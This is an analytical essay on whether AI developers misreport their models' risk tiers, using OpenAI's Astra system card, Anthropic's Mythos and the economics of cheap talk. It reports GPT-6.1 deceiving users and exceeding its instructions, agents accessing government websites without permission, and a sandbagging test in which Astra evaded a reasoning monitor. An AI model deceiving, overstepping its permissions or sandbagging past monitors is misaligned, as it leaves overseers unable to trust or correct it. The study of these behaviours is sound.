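OpenAI accepted what was probably a larger loss in September. On the 28th it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain also cited high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

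These are failures of alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's risk tiers measure ability, so they do not cover deception. OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating because it believed the model mostly respected its limits and had safeguards around it. The problem with GPT-6.1 was that it did not respect its limits well enough.

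The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned release over bad test results. That makes it somewhat harder to believe that the company would misreport a tier to avoid a few weeks' delay. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them and goes beyond its instructions. It has no such reason in biology, because a model that helps a novice culture a pathogen doesn't harm customers who use it for office work. The timing may also have mattered. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when technology companies were under pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models.

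### Danger as advertising

A high danger rating can also benefit a developer. A model that can break into well-defended computers must be very good at software, and a warning about it will reach people who would never read a table of test scores. Since at least 2019, critics have accused AI companies of exploiting this.

In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in a convincing style, but declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then newspapers had made GPT-2 famous as the AI that was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of stoking fear to get attention. Two computer science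 graduates had built their own copy in August, so withholding the model had delayed others by only a few months.

Holding back GPT-2 cost OpenAI almost nothing, because it was not selling the model. Microsoft's first investment came in July, between two stages of the release, though nothing shows that the publicity around GPT-2 attracted the money. A year later, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an online service instead of publishing the model. It said it did this partly so that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. The service also brought in revenue. Since then, developers have often had both safety and commercial reasons to keep control of a model.

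The dispute returned on a larger scale on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale. It gave access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk. Because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, the company made this decision case by case, and critics could more easily suspect a publicity stunt than if a written rule had required it.

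Critics first complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a critic who did not doubt some of the results but could not tell under what conditions Anthropic had found the flaws or how much people had helped. The critic suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Other skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several hacking tests and had gone on sale without a catastrophe. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) cited fairly modest praise from early users, who said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than older models, scanned code faster and helped experts reduce false alarms.

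Some outsiders were able to test it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, although AI hacking skills were already rising quickly. In one simulated network, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while no other model completed it.

The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It separates two skills an attacker needs, which are finding a flaw in software and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make the program do something it should not.

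Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploitation tests into one index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some testers used an early internal version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Scores on several tests were also so near the maximum that a better model could not score much higher, but newer, harder tests showed the gap.

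The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free usage for the search, and a company that spends far more on searching will find more flaws even with an old tool. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as good as elite security researchers but saw no new types of flaw. The toughest test was on curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it went deeper than earlier tools.

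Epoch AI concluded that Mythos' abilities were not just hype, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. But Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer video on Mythos had struck some people as alarmist, put the chance that people had exaggerated those abilities at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

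Epoch AI's findings make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but they can't show why it announced the danger so prominently, because a company can advertise with a true statement. Anthropic's defenders argue that a company that wanted only to profit from Mythos would have sold it to everyone instead of forgoing the revenue and giving away usage.

This reply is much stronger for Mythos than it would have been for GPT-2, since by 2026 there were plenty of willing buyers. But Anthropic sacrificed less than the reply suggests. The $100 million was a limit on free usage, presumably valued at the prices Anthropic charges, so the cost to the company was lower. Anthropic could also use the computing power Mythos didn't need to serve customers of other Claude models, much as OpenAI moved GPUs from Astra to other work. And a restricted launch can prepare a market for later sales. Anthropic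 probably did give up money, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the publicity was worth more.

The behavior of the rest of the industry also counts against the view that danger is good advertising. If fear sold AI, most large technology companies would use it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2023 that AGI did not worry him at all. However, those remarks were about machines taking over the world, which may put customers off, while a specific, useful and slightly alarming skill such as hacking is easier to sell.

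OpenAI has promoted Astra for the same cybersecurity skills that it cited in rating the model Critical. *The Work Now Within Reach*, a promotional article by OpenAI executive Friar, lists cybersecurity among the areas where Astra leads the field. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI cited that score on 1 September to explain the Critical rating, and two days later used it as a selling point on the model's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Because OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the test's material in training, it had built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra also did far better than its predecessor on that one.

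The way the news came out also fits the advertising view. OpenAI told Axios before anyone else that Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the public learned of GPT-6.1's deception from the *Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI confirmed it afterwards. A company would behave this way if it thought reports of a model's excessive power were flattering and reports of its dishonesty were embarrassing. Two announcements are weak evidence, though, and OpenAI had itself disclosed earlier that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission.

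### Which dangers have buyers

Banks and software companies will pay for the skill that makes a model dangerous in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing it and exploiting it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, made this point to Epoch AI's readers in its own published assessment, which credited the new models with doing a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks. Fear also adds to the demand. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that companies and governments were "clamoring" for Mythos and its OpenAI counterpart because they wanted to know what they would face once attackers had similar tools.

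A developer therefore has reasons to rate a model high for cyber danger if it can still sell the model afterwards. Astra, for example, received the highest possible rating and had a general release within weeks. If a Critical rating had kept the model off the market for a year, the advertising would hardly have made up for the delay.

Biological danger has no obvious market of this kind. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, whereas drug companies employ experts. These companies will pay for a model that is good at biology, but a developer can sell them one without mentioning weapons. A government might want to learn what such a model could do in an enemy's hands, but it would need a few tests for that rather than thousands of subscriptions. Defenders also gain less from early access, because a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best, while a software company can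 often repair a flaw within days of finding it. A high rating also requires safeguards that can hinder legitimate biologists. Of the three categories, biology gives a developer the most reason to choose a low rating.

Developers are the first users of AI that speeds up AI research. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, and each researcher in the top tenth by usage was using more than $7,000 worth. The company sells similar capabilities to other businesses for software engineering, but it would have little desire to sell a fully automated AI researcher to its rivals. Investors are the outsiders who most want to hear about such a system.

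A public claim is enough for them, and a risk tier adds little. A High rating for self-improvement also puts little extra burden on a developer, which would want most of the required security controls anyway to protect its models from theft. A Critical rating would halt development and cut off the progress that investors were paying for, so a developer has a strong reason to stay below it, even while boasting about automating its research.

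## A simple model of reporting capability to two audiences

A developer usually wants investors to believe its model is very capable and regulators to believe it is not capable enough to be dangerous. Economists have studied speakers in this position since the 1980s. Their work and a simple inequality help predict when a developer gains by understating its model's danger and when by overstating it.

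### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and it can't be verified. OpenAI's remark that the AGI era had begun is close to cheap talk, because by then no contract depended on the term "AGI".

Cheap talk can still carry information. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and might get either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will in effect report only a rough range, not an exact value.

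A developer raising money is like the Sally who wants the better job regardless of her ability. Nearly every developer would like investors to think its models are advanced, so investors should learn little from that claim alone.

Lying often has drawbacks for the speaker, though. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying figures and a dislike of lying. In Kartik's model, speakers still exaggerate, but listeners expect this and discount what they hear. They would therefore underrate anyone who told the truth, which gives even a scrupulous developer a reason to overstate its models' capabilities. Speakers exaggerate less when the drawbacks of lying are greater.

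### Adding a second audience

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) found in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a speaker who would be honest with each of two audiences in private will also be honest when addressing both in public. Some speakers, however, would be honest only in public. For example, a firm may want bond raters to think its profits are high and its labor union to think they are low, so neither can trust what the firm says in private. In public, the firm's incentives to overstate and understate its profits may cancel out, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. But if a speaker badly wants to mislead one audience, honest communication with the other may become impossible in public.

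The same reasoning works for a developer that must make a single public statement about its model. Suppose the developer gains $300 million if investors believe its model is powerful and they are right, but only $100 million if they are wrong, because customers soon find out. If regulators believe the model is powerful, they will require safeguards that cost $200 million.

| | Developer calls it powerful | Developer calls it ordinary |
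|---|---|---|
| Model is powerful | 300 − 200 = $100m gain | 0 |
| Model is ordinary | 100 − 200 = $100m loss | 0 |

The developer would call either model powerful if only investors were listening, and ordinary if only regulators were. When both are listening, it does best by telling the truth. This result depends on false claims being worth less than true ones. If a false claim also brought in $300 million, the developer would call every model powerful, and neither audience would learn anything.

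Even when a developer does better by telling the truth than by lying, it may do better still by being vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two employees who hope for the same promotion. If each would stay as long as they had a chance, the boss can keep both by not revealing who will get it. Similarly, if investors would invest and regulators would not intervene when the developer made no clear statement, the developer in the table would get the investment and avoid the safeguards. Being vague would then be worth $200 million more than honesty for a powerful model and $100 million more for an ordinary one. That may be part of the appeal of calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Brockman did.

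Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a firm that reveals information about itself through a financing contract instead of words. A competitor can also see the contract's terms and reacts to what it infers from them. The main result is that the reasonable outcomes are those that maximize the firm's expected gross profit, calculated before it learns its private information. Strong and weak firms therefore often choose the same terms, so neither investors nor the competitor can tell them apart.

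The nearest published parallel to an AI developer is a regulated utility. Spiegel and Spulber (1997), in *Capital structure with countervailing incentives*, note that a utility wants investors to think its costs are low, because that raises its share value, and wants its regulator to think they are high, because that raises the prices it may charge. When the planned investment is small or medium-sized, utilities with different costs may finance it differently and so reveal their costs. When it is large, they all use the same mix of debt and shares. For the largest projects, they do so because a utility that revealed its costs would lose more with one audience than it gained with the other. By analogy, developers with a lot at stake with both audiences might publish similar ratings for quite different models.

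The theory has some experimental support. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play Farrell and Gibbons' games for money, with one listener and then with two. In all ten comparisons, the theory correctly predicted whether speakers would become more honest, less honest or neither. Listeners adjusted their trust correctly in eight. They tended to focus on their own relationship with the speaker and partly ignore the other listener, although they improved with practice. If regulators have the same habit, they will pay too little attention to what a developer tells investors. However, students playing for about $30 are only a rough guide to how government agencies behave.

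Real developers make AGI claims in one vocabulary and publish risk tiers in another, whereas the speakers in these games make a single statement to both audiences. Anyone can read both the claims and the tiers, but the opposing temptations cancel out only if readers can translate between the two vocabularies.

A risk tier is also not cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate the difference with an accounting choice from the inflationary 1970s. Firms could report lower profits, and so usually pay less tax, by assuming that they sold their newest and most expensive stock first. Many were slow to do so, possibly because they wanted the stock market to see high profits. Their tax bill depended directly on the reported figure, not just on what the tax authority believed. Similarly, a Critical rating obliges OpenAI to pay for safeguards even if no regulator believes the rating. A model of risk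 tiers therefore has to include this cost.

### When understating pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money on something else. The same calculation for a developer whose model belongs in a high tier needs four quantities:

- *C* is the cost of the high tier, including safeguards, delay and lost sales.
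- *B* is the value of the prestige that the tier brings.
- *q* is the probability that someone detects an understated tier.
- *P* is what the developer loses if that happens, including fines, lost trust and the safeguards it must then add.

An honest developer gains *B* and pays *C*. A developer that understates the tier gets neither the prestige nor the bill, but loses *qP* on average. Understating therefore pays only if

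*C* − *B* > *qP*

or, dividing both sides by *P*, only while *q* is below (*C* − *B*)/*P*.

Nobody has published these quantities for a real model, so the figures here are illustrative. Let *C* be $400 million, *B* $150 million and *P* $1 billion. Honesty costs the developer $250 million. Understating costs an average of $100 million if the chance of detection, *q*, is 10%, which makes it cheaper than honesty, but $400 million if the chance is 40%. The two cost the same at *q* = 0.25.

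AGI claims add another cost. Suppose a low tier contradicts what the developer has said about AGI, and the embarrassment costs it $100 million. Readers can spot the contradiction in published documents, so the developer pays this even if nobody proves the tier wrong. Understating now saves only $150 million, and the cut-off falls to 0.15. If the embarrassment came only after somebody proved the tier wrong, it would instead raise *P* to $1.1 billion, and the cut-off would fall only to about 0.23. A contradiction that readers can see for themselves therefore deters understating much more than one that needs an investigation.

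| Illustrative case | *C* ($m) | *B* ($m) | *P* ($m) | Understating pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 400 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Visible contradiction costs a further $100m | 400 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| Little prestige | 400 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.38 |
| Cheap safeguards | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Small penalty | 400 | 150 | 200 | Pays at any *q* |
| Danger sells | 400 | 500 | 1,000 | Never pays |

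With the small penalty, understating saves $250 million and even certain detection costs only $200 million, so better detection alone would not help.

When a high risk rating attracts customers, developers have an incentive to overstate risk instead of understating it. A developer that gives a high rating to a model that belongs in a low tier would gain *B* − *C*, or $100 million in the table, minus the expected loss from being caught exaggerating. That loss is probably small, because a regulator has little reason to punish a company for excessive caution. Customers might notice that the model is less capable than its rating implied, but only after buying it.

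In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker wrote that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment, but he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. If the same is true of companies, regulators would achieve more by improving detection than by raising fines.

The penalty also depends on what the rules forbid. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models separate penalties for saying something literally untrue and for leaving the listener with a false belief. A higher penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration, but it also makes reports less informative, because speakers stick more closely to prescribed terms that describe the facts imperfectly. A higher penalty for deception makes reports more informative and more exaggerated, though listeners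 can predict the exaggeration and allow for it. If a law fined developers only for untrue statements, a developer could accurately report its scores on tests that it knew had missed a dangerous ability. It would face no fine, and *P* would consist only of whatever trust it lost.

### Predictions

The model predicts that developers will understate a capability when safeguards are expensive, a high risk tier brings little prestige, and outsiders would struggle to prove the rating wrong. Biology fits these conditions best. Dangerous biological capabilities lack buyers, outsiders would need trials with real novices to measure how much an AI model helps novices, and a low tier would rarely contradict the developer's AGI claims.

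Under this model, developers would overstate dangerous capabilities where those capabilities help sell the product, most likely in cybersecurity. Understating them there would also be risky, because customers and rival companies can run their own hacking tests.

The model's predictions for AI self-improvement depend on the risk tier. A High rating costs OpenAI little, as in the table's row for cheap safeguards, but a Critical rating would halt development. If the halt cost $5 billion and the other starting figures stayed the same, the developer would gain by understating its model's capability even if it were certain to be caught. The main deterrent would be the embarrassment of visibly contradicting its own claims about automated research. With these figures, even certain detection would deter the developer only if that embarrassment cost it more than $3.85 billion.

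Where the two scales measure different things, AGI claims should do little to keep developers from misreporting their risk tiers. Stricter enforcement of a developer's own standard may not help much either. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) analyzes speakers who are worse off when they depart from a standard that only they can see, such as an auditor's internal score. Greater pressure to follow the standard can move reports towards the standard's errors as well as towards the truth. A developer that chooses its own tests and interprets the results is in a similar position. It could follow its safety framework exactly and still publish a wrong tier that nobody could compare with its AGI claims.

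These predictions affect how much a rating reveals about a developer's honesty. If a high cybersecurity tier helps sell a model, an honest developer with a dangerous model and a boastful one with a harmless model would both choose a high tier. Similarly, a low biological tier could come from an honest developer with a harmless model or a dishonest one with a dangerous model. Ratings that go against the developer's interest, such as a high tier in biology or a low one in cybersecurity, are better evidence that it reported what it found.

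### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the developer knows the correct tier. In practice, the developer's tests may miss an ability, and it may publish a tier that is too low without meaning to mislead. Uncertainty also weakens the deterrent. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its AI model has crossed the threshold, it can expect a penalty for a low rating only if the threshold has been crossed. With the starting figures, this raises the cut-off for *q* from 0.25 to 0.625. The developer could then choose the low tier even when detection is fairly likely, while still believing that tier is probably correct.

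People may also persuade themselves of a convenient answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest when developers assess their own models, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a model early to meet a deadline. A manager who believes a low rating as a result will not expect anyone to prove it wrong, so penalties work poorly on that manager, whatever the true value of *q*. Requiring tests that the manager cannot narrow may work better.

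Staff who would object to a false tier give the developer a reason to be honest because, apart from any dislike of lying, they make detection more likely. If ten people know that a tier is false and each has an independent 3% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. With the starting figures, that is just enough to make honesty the better choice for the developer. A developer could lower the chance of exposure by telling fewer people or by making it more dangerous to speak out.

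Developers also deal with the same regulators repeatedly, whereas Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation. If exposure also cost the developer $100 million in lost trust on each of its next five models, *P* would rise to $1.5 billion and the cut-off would fall to about 0.17. But repeated dealings can also discourage honesty. If a government responds to one high rating by restricting who may buy the developer's later models, as officials did with GPT-5.6 over security concerns, the developer will count those future restrictions as a further reason not to give another high rating.

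## How a classification can shift without a false statement

A penalty for a wrong tier deters a developer only if somebody can show that the tier is wrong. Often nobody can, because a tier results from a series of decisions that have more than one defensible answer. A developer that settles every doubtful decision in the same direction can move a model down a tier while reporting each score correctly. It can also keep the model in the same tier and rewrite its policy so that the tier requires less.

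Honest developers make the same kinds of decisions, since tests go out of date and early policies turn out to be badly worded. Such decisions are therefore not evidence of bias by themselves, but they might be if they consistently lean in one direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has enough detail to check this for one model.

### Wording the threshold

Before any testing, a developer decides how much harm its policy will cover. OpenAI's tiers concern harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. As Anterola and colleagues note, laws in California and New York set a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could be a catastrophe under those laws but fall below OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document,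 the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The threshold must describe an ability. OpenAI defines High self-improvement as having the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving each of its researchers a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Honest people could disagree about whether an agent that writes good code but needs frequent correction meets that definition.

One version of the Critical threshold is more exact. It requires the model to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Nobody can confirm this until those months have passed, which is late to start adding safeguards. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but this is vague again.

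A model can be rated Critical for cybersecurity if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In OpenAI's own trials, Astra broke into a browser and an operating-system kernel. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but a developer that wanted the lower tier could have argued that two products are not "many".

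### Choosing tests and indicative thresholds

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about how much a model helps novices, but none of its four automated tests involves novices. OpenAI hypothesizes that beginners struggle most with hands-on laboratory skill, so it asks the model to explain failed experiments and supply know-how that rarely appears in print. If beginners mostly fail for another reason, such as being unable to get the materials, accurate scores could still lead to the wrong tier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so OpenAI can change them without amending its policy.

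Each test also needs an indicative threshold, and for three of the four, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert score. On a virology test, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%. The groups are small. Only 12 scientists took TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, so its threshold is roughly the third-best person's score, and replacing one volunteer could have changed it.

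For the fourth test, OpenAI uses the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would get, which is 80%. A group's most common answer tends to be better than a typical member's, so this is a demanding standard. All of these choices are reasonable, but a threshold about novices doesn't require using the 80th percentile of experts instead of the 50th.

OpenAI says that indicative thresholds for Critical biology are difficult to set, and calls its current ones preliminary. It set the thresholds for three new tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. On an older test of predicting how well altered virus shells will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against an indicative threshold of 0.600. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have exceeded a threshold of 0.5. Astra fell much further short on two of the new tests, scoring 0.40 against 0.60 and 0.45 against 0.75,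 so a modest change to those thresholds would not have changed the result.

The usual protection is to set the threshold before seeing any scores. OpenAI's framework describes its indicative thresholds as "pre-determined", but outsiders can check this only if the company publishes the thresholds before testing starts.

### How hard to try

Eliciting a model's full capabilities takes time and computing power, and testers decide when to stop. In the browser trial, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. If the testers had stopped after a day, they could have accurately reported that Astra had failed to break into the browser.

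A shorter time limit also makes testing cheaper. One of OpenAI's self-improvement tests, PostTrainBench Lite, gives the model five hours to improve a small language model, while the full version allows ten. The shorter limit may be a sensible way to save money, but it can lower the score.

The number of attempts matters too. Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A developer could quote whichever figure suited its purpose, though the first matters more to an attacker who can try again and the second to a business that wants reliable work.

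The model itself may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's staff told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. A developer that can't detect sandbagging could in good faith publish a score that is too low.

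### How to count a refusal

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal during a test can hide an ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up by doing the work or knowing the specialists. Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly and refused many of the others. If refusals count as successes, including replies that held back part of the answer, the score is 90.00%. The indicative threshold is 80%, so whether Astra reaches it depends on how refusals are counted.

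Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks and also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Excluding refusals here would make the score 38 out of 44, or 86%.

Astra needed 48 correct answers out of 60 to score 80%, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 questions it refused right. Random guessing among the four options would have added about four correct answers and brought the score to 70%. If Astra knew the refused answers as often as the others, it would have added about 14 and reached 86%. As estimates of Astra's ability, 63.33% is therefore almost certainly too low and 90.00% is probably a little high.

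OpenAI used the cautious rule and counted refusals as successes, as it had in earlier system cards. The table compares the three rules on all four tests. The middle column is calculated from OpenAI's two figures, assuming that each refusal originally scored zero.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60% | 63.11% |
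| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 43% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57% | 63.46% |

Only the tacit-knowledge result depends on counting refusals as correct. If they had counted as wrong, Astra would have exceeded two indicative thresholds instead of three. This cautious rule probably placed little extra burden on OpenAI, because it already had High safeguards for biology in place. The rule will matter more as safety training improves. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100% under this rule, but zero if refusals counted as wrong.

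### Which version to test

Testing a "helpful-only" version, which developers train not to refuse, avoids much of this problem. OpenAI ran such a version on its Critical biology tests alongside the ordinary one and took the better result. The ordinary version scored higher on predicting the effects of changes to a protein (0.40 against 0.35) but lower on predicting which animals' cells a coronavirus could enter (0.42 against 0.45). A developer that tests only one version may therefore miss the higher score.

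A developer also decides which models to test. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. A compressed or adjusted copy of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless the company has reason to expect a significant increase in ability.

### Choosing among honest results

Suppose a developer has five equally defensible tests of one ability, each scored out of 100. Each score is the model's true ability plus an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Any single test is right on average, but picking the lowest score means picking the one with the most negative error. The lowest of five draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations below the center, so the lowest score understates the model's true ability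 by an average of about 5.8 points (1.163 × 5).

| Number of tests | Average understatement if the developer reports the lowest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |

A few points can decide which tier a model falls in. If a model's true ability is 83 and the indicative threshold is 80, a single test will put it below the threshold 27% of the time. At least one of five tests will do so about 80% of the time, but the average of all five will do so only about 9% of the time.

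Real tests of the same ability usually share some errors, which weakens the effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, reporting the lowest of five scores understates ability by about 4.1 points. This selection happens, even unintentionally, whenever staff look harder for faults in a test after a surprisingly high score than after a low one.

SecureBio's results for Astra show how a developer could support different claims about the same model by choosing which scores to cite. On two versions of SecureBio's virology test, Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen. On a test about human pathogens it roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol, with 65.9% against 66.5%, and on another test it did worse, with 61.6% against 67.6%. A developer could truthfully cite the first two results as a record in a launch announcement and the other two as no advance in a safety document, though OpenAI published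 all four.

### Retiring tests

Developers drop tests that have become saturated, meaning that strong models all score too high to be told apart. OpenAI is considering dropping the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench for this reason. Astra scored above the indicative threshold on both. Without them, it would be above one threshold out of two instead of three out of four, though its abilities would be the same.

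A saturated test cannot distinguish between two strong models, but it can still show that a model exceeds a fixed threshold. If a developer replaces each test its models pass with a harder one, it can therefore raise the standard for a tier in practice without changing the written threshold. The developer may have good reasons to replace a test, since questions leak into training data and high scores can be poor predictors of performance in real laboratory work.

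OpenAI's recent decisions to retire some tests seem not to have lowered any of Astra's ratings in biology or cybersecurity. It dropped the tests it had used for the High tier in cybersecurity, but Astra was already well beyond that tier. It is also dropping two tests for the Critical tier in biology, and it published Astra's scores on them a final time. Astra scored 0% on one, which had an indicative threshold of 30%, and about 11% on the other, which had a threshold of 90%, so keeping the tests would not have raised its biology tier.

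Replacing tests matters more in self-improvement, where OpenAI rated Astra below High. The company had introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. One old test was close to saturation. Another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions, which made scores too low, so dropping it removed that error.

### The final judgment

No published rule sets how many indicative thresholds a model must pass to enter a tier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the results, and if no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may end its review without further study. If some scores do, the outcome depends partly on whether the company requires proof that the model has the ability or proof that it lacks it. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed the real threshold. A company that must rule the ability out to avoid the higher tier will assign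 that tier, while a company that waits for proof of the ability will not.

OpenAI took the cautious approach to Astra twice. It made a preliminary Critical finding in August, and it treats the model as High in biology as a precaution. It says studies of how much the model helps people in a real laboratory may change the biology rating.

The choices OpenAI disclosed for Astra in biology and cybersecurity mostly raised its ratings. The biology choices are better evidence of good faith, because a high cybersecurity rating can help sell a model.

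### Changing what a tier requires

A developer can change more classifications by rewriting its policy than by any choice about a single model, because the new policy applies to every later model. OpenAI rewrote its policy in April 2025, and Anthropic did so in February 2026.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | No release above "medium" risk | A High model may go out if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
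| OpenAI: rivals | No allowance for what rivals release | OpenAI may reduce safeguards, on conditions, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
| OpenAI: persuasion | A category with risk tiers | Outside the framework |
| Anthropic: pausing | Would pause if it found certain capabilities | No commitment to pause unilaterally |
| Anthropic: cyberattacks | A category with its threshold still undecided | No category |

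Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped its "medium" limit. The change was smaller than it looks, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new tiers describe what a model can do without safeguards. A High model with excellent safeguards might have counted as medium under the old rules. But OpenAI did replace a fixed limit with its own judgment of whether safeguards are good enough.

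In June 2025, two months after revising the framework, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but OpenAI had openly given the same prospect as a reason for the revision. Until then it had been able to rely on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, and it expected that to change soon.

OpenAI presented the removal of the two lowest tiers as a simplification, since each remaining tier came with specific commitments. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz replied that the full scale had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Without a medium tier, readers have less warning that a model is getting close to High.

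OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It promised to handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. Mowshowitz objected more generally that the framework covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure.

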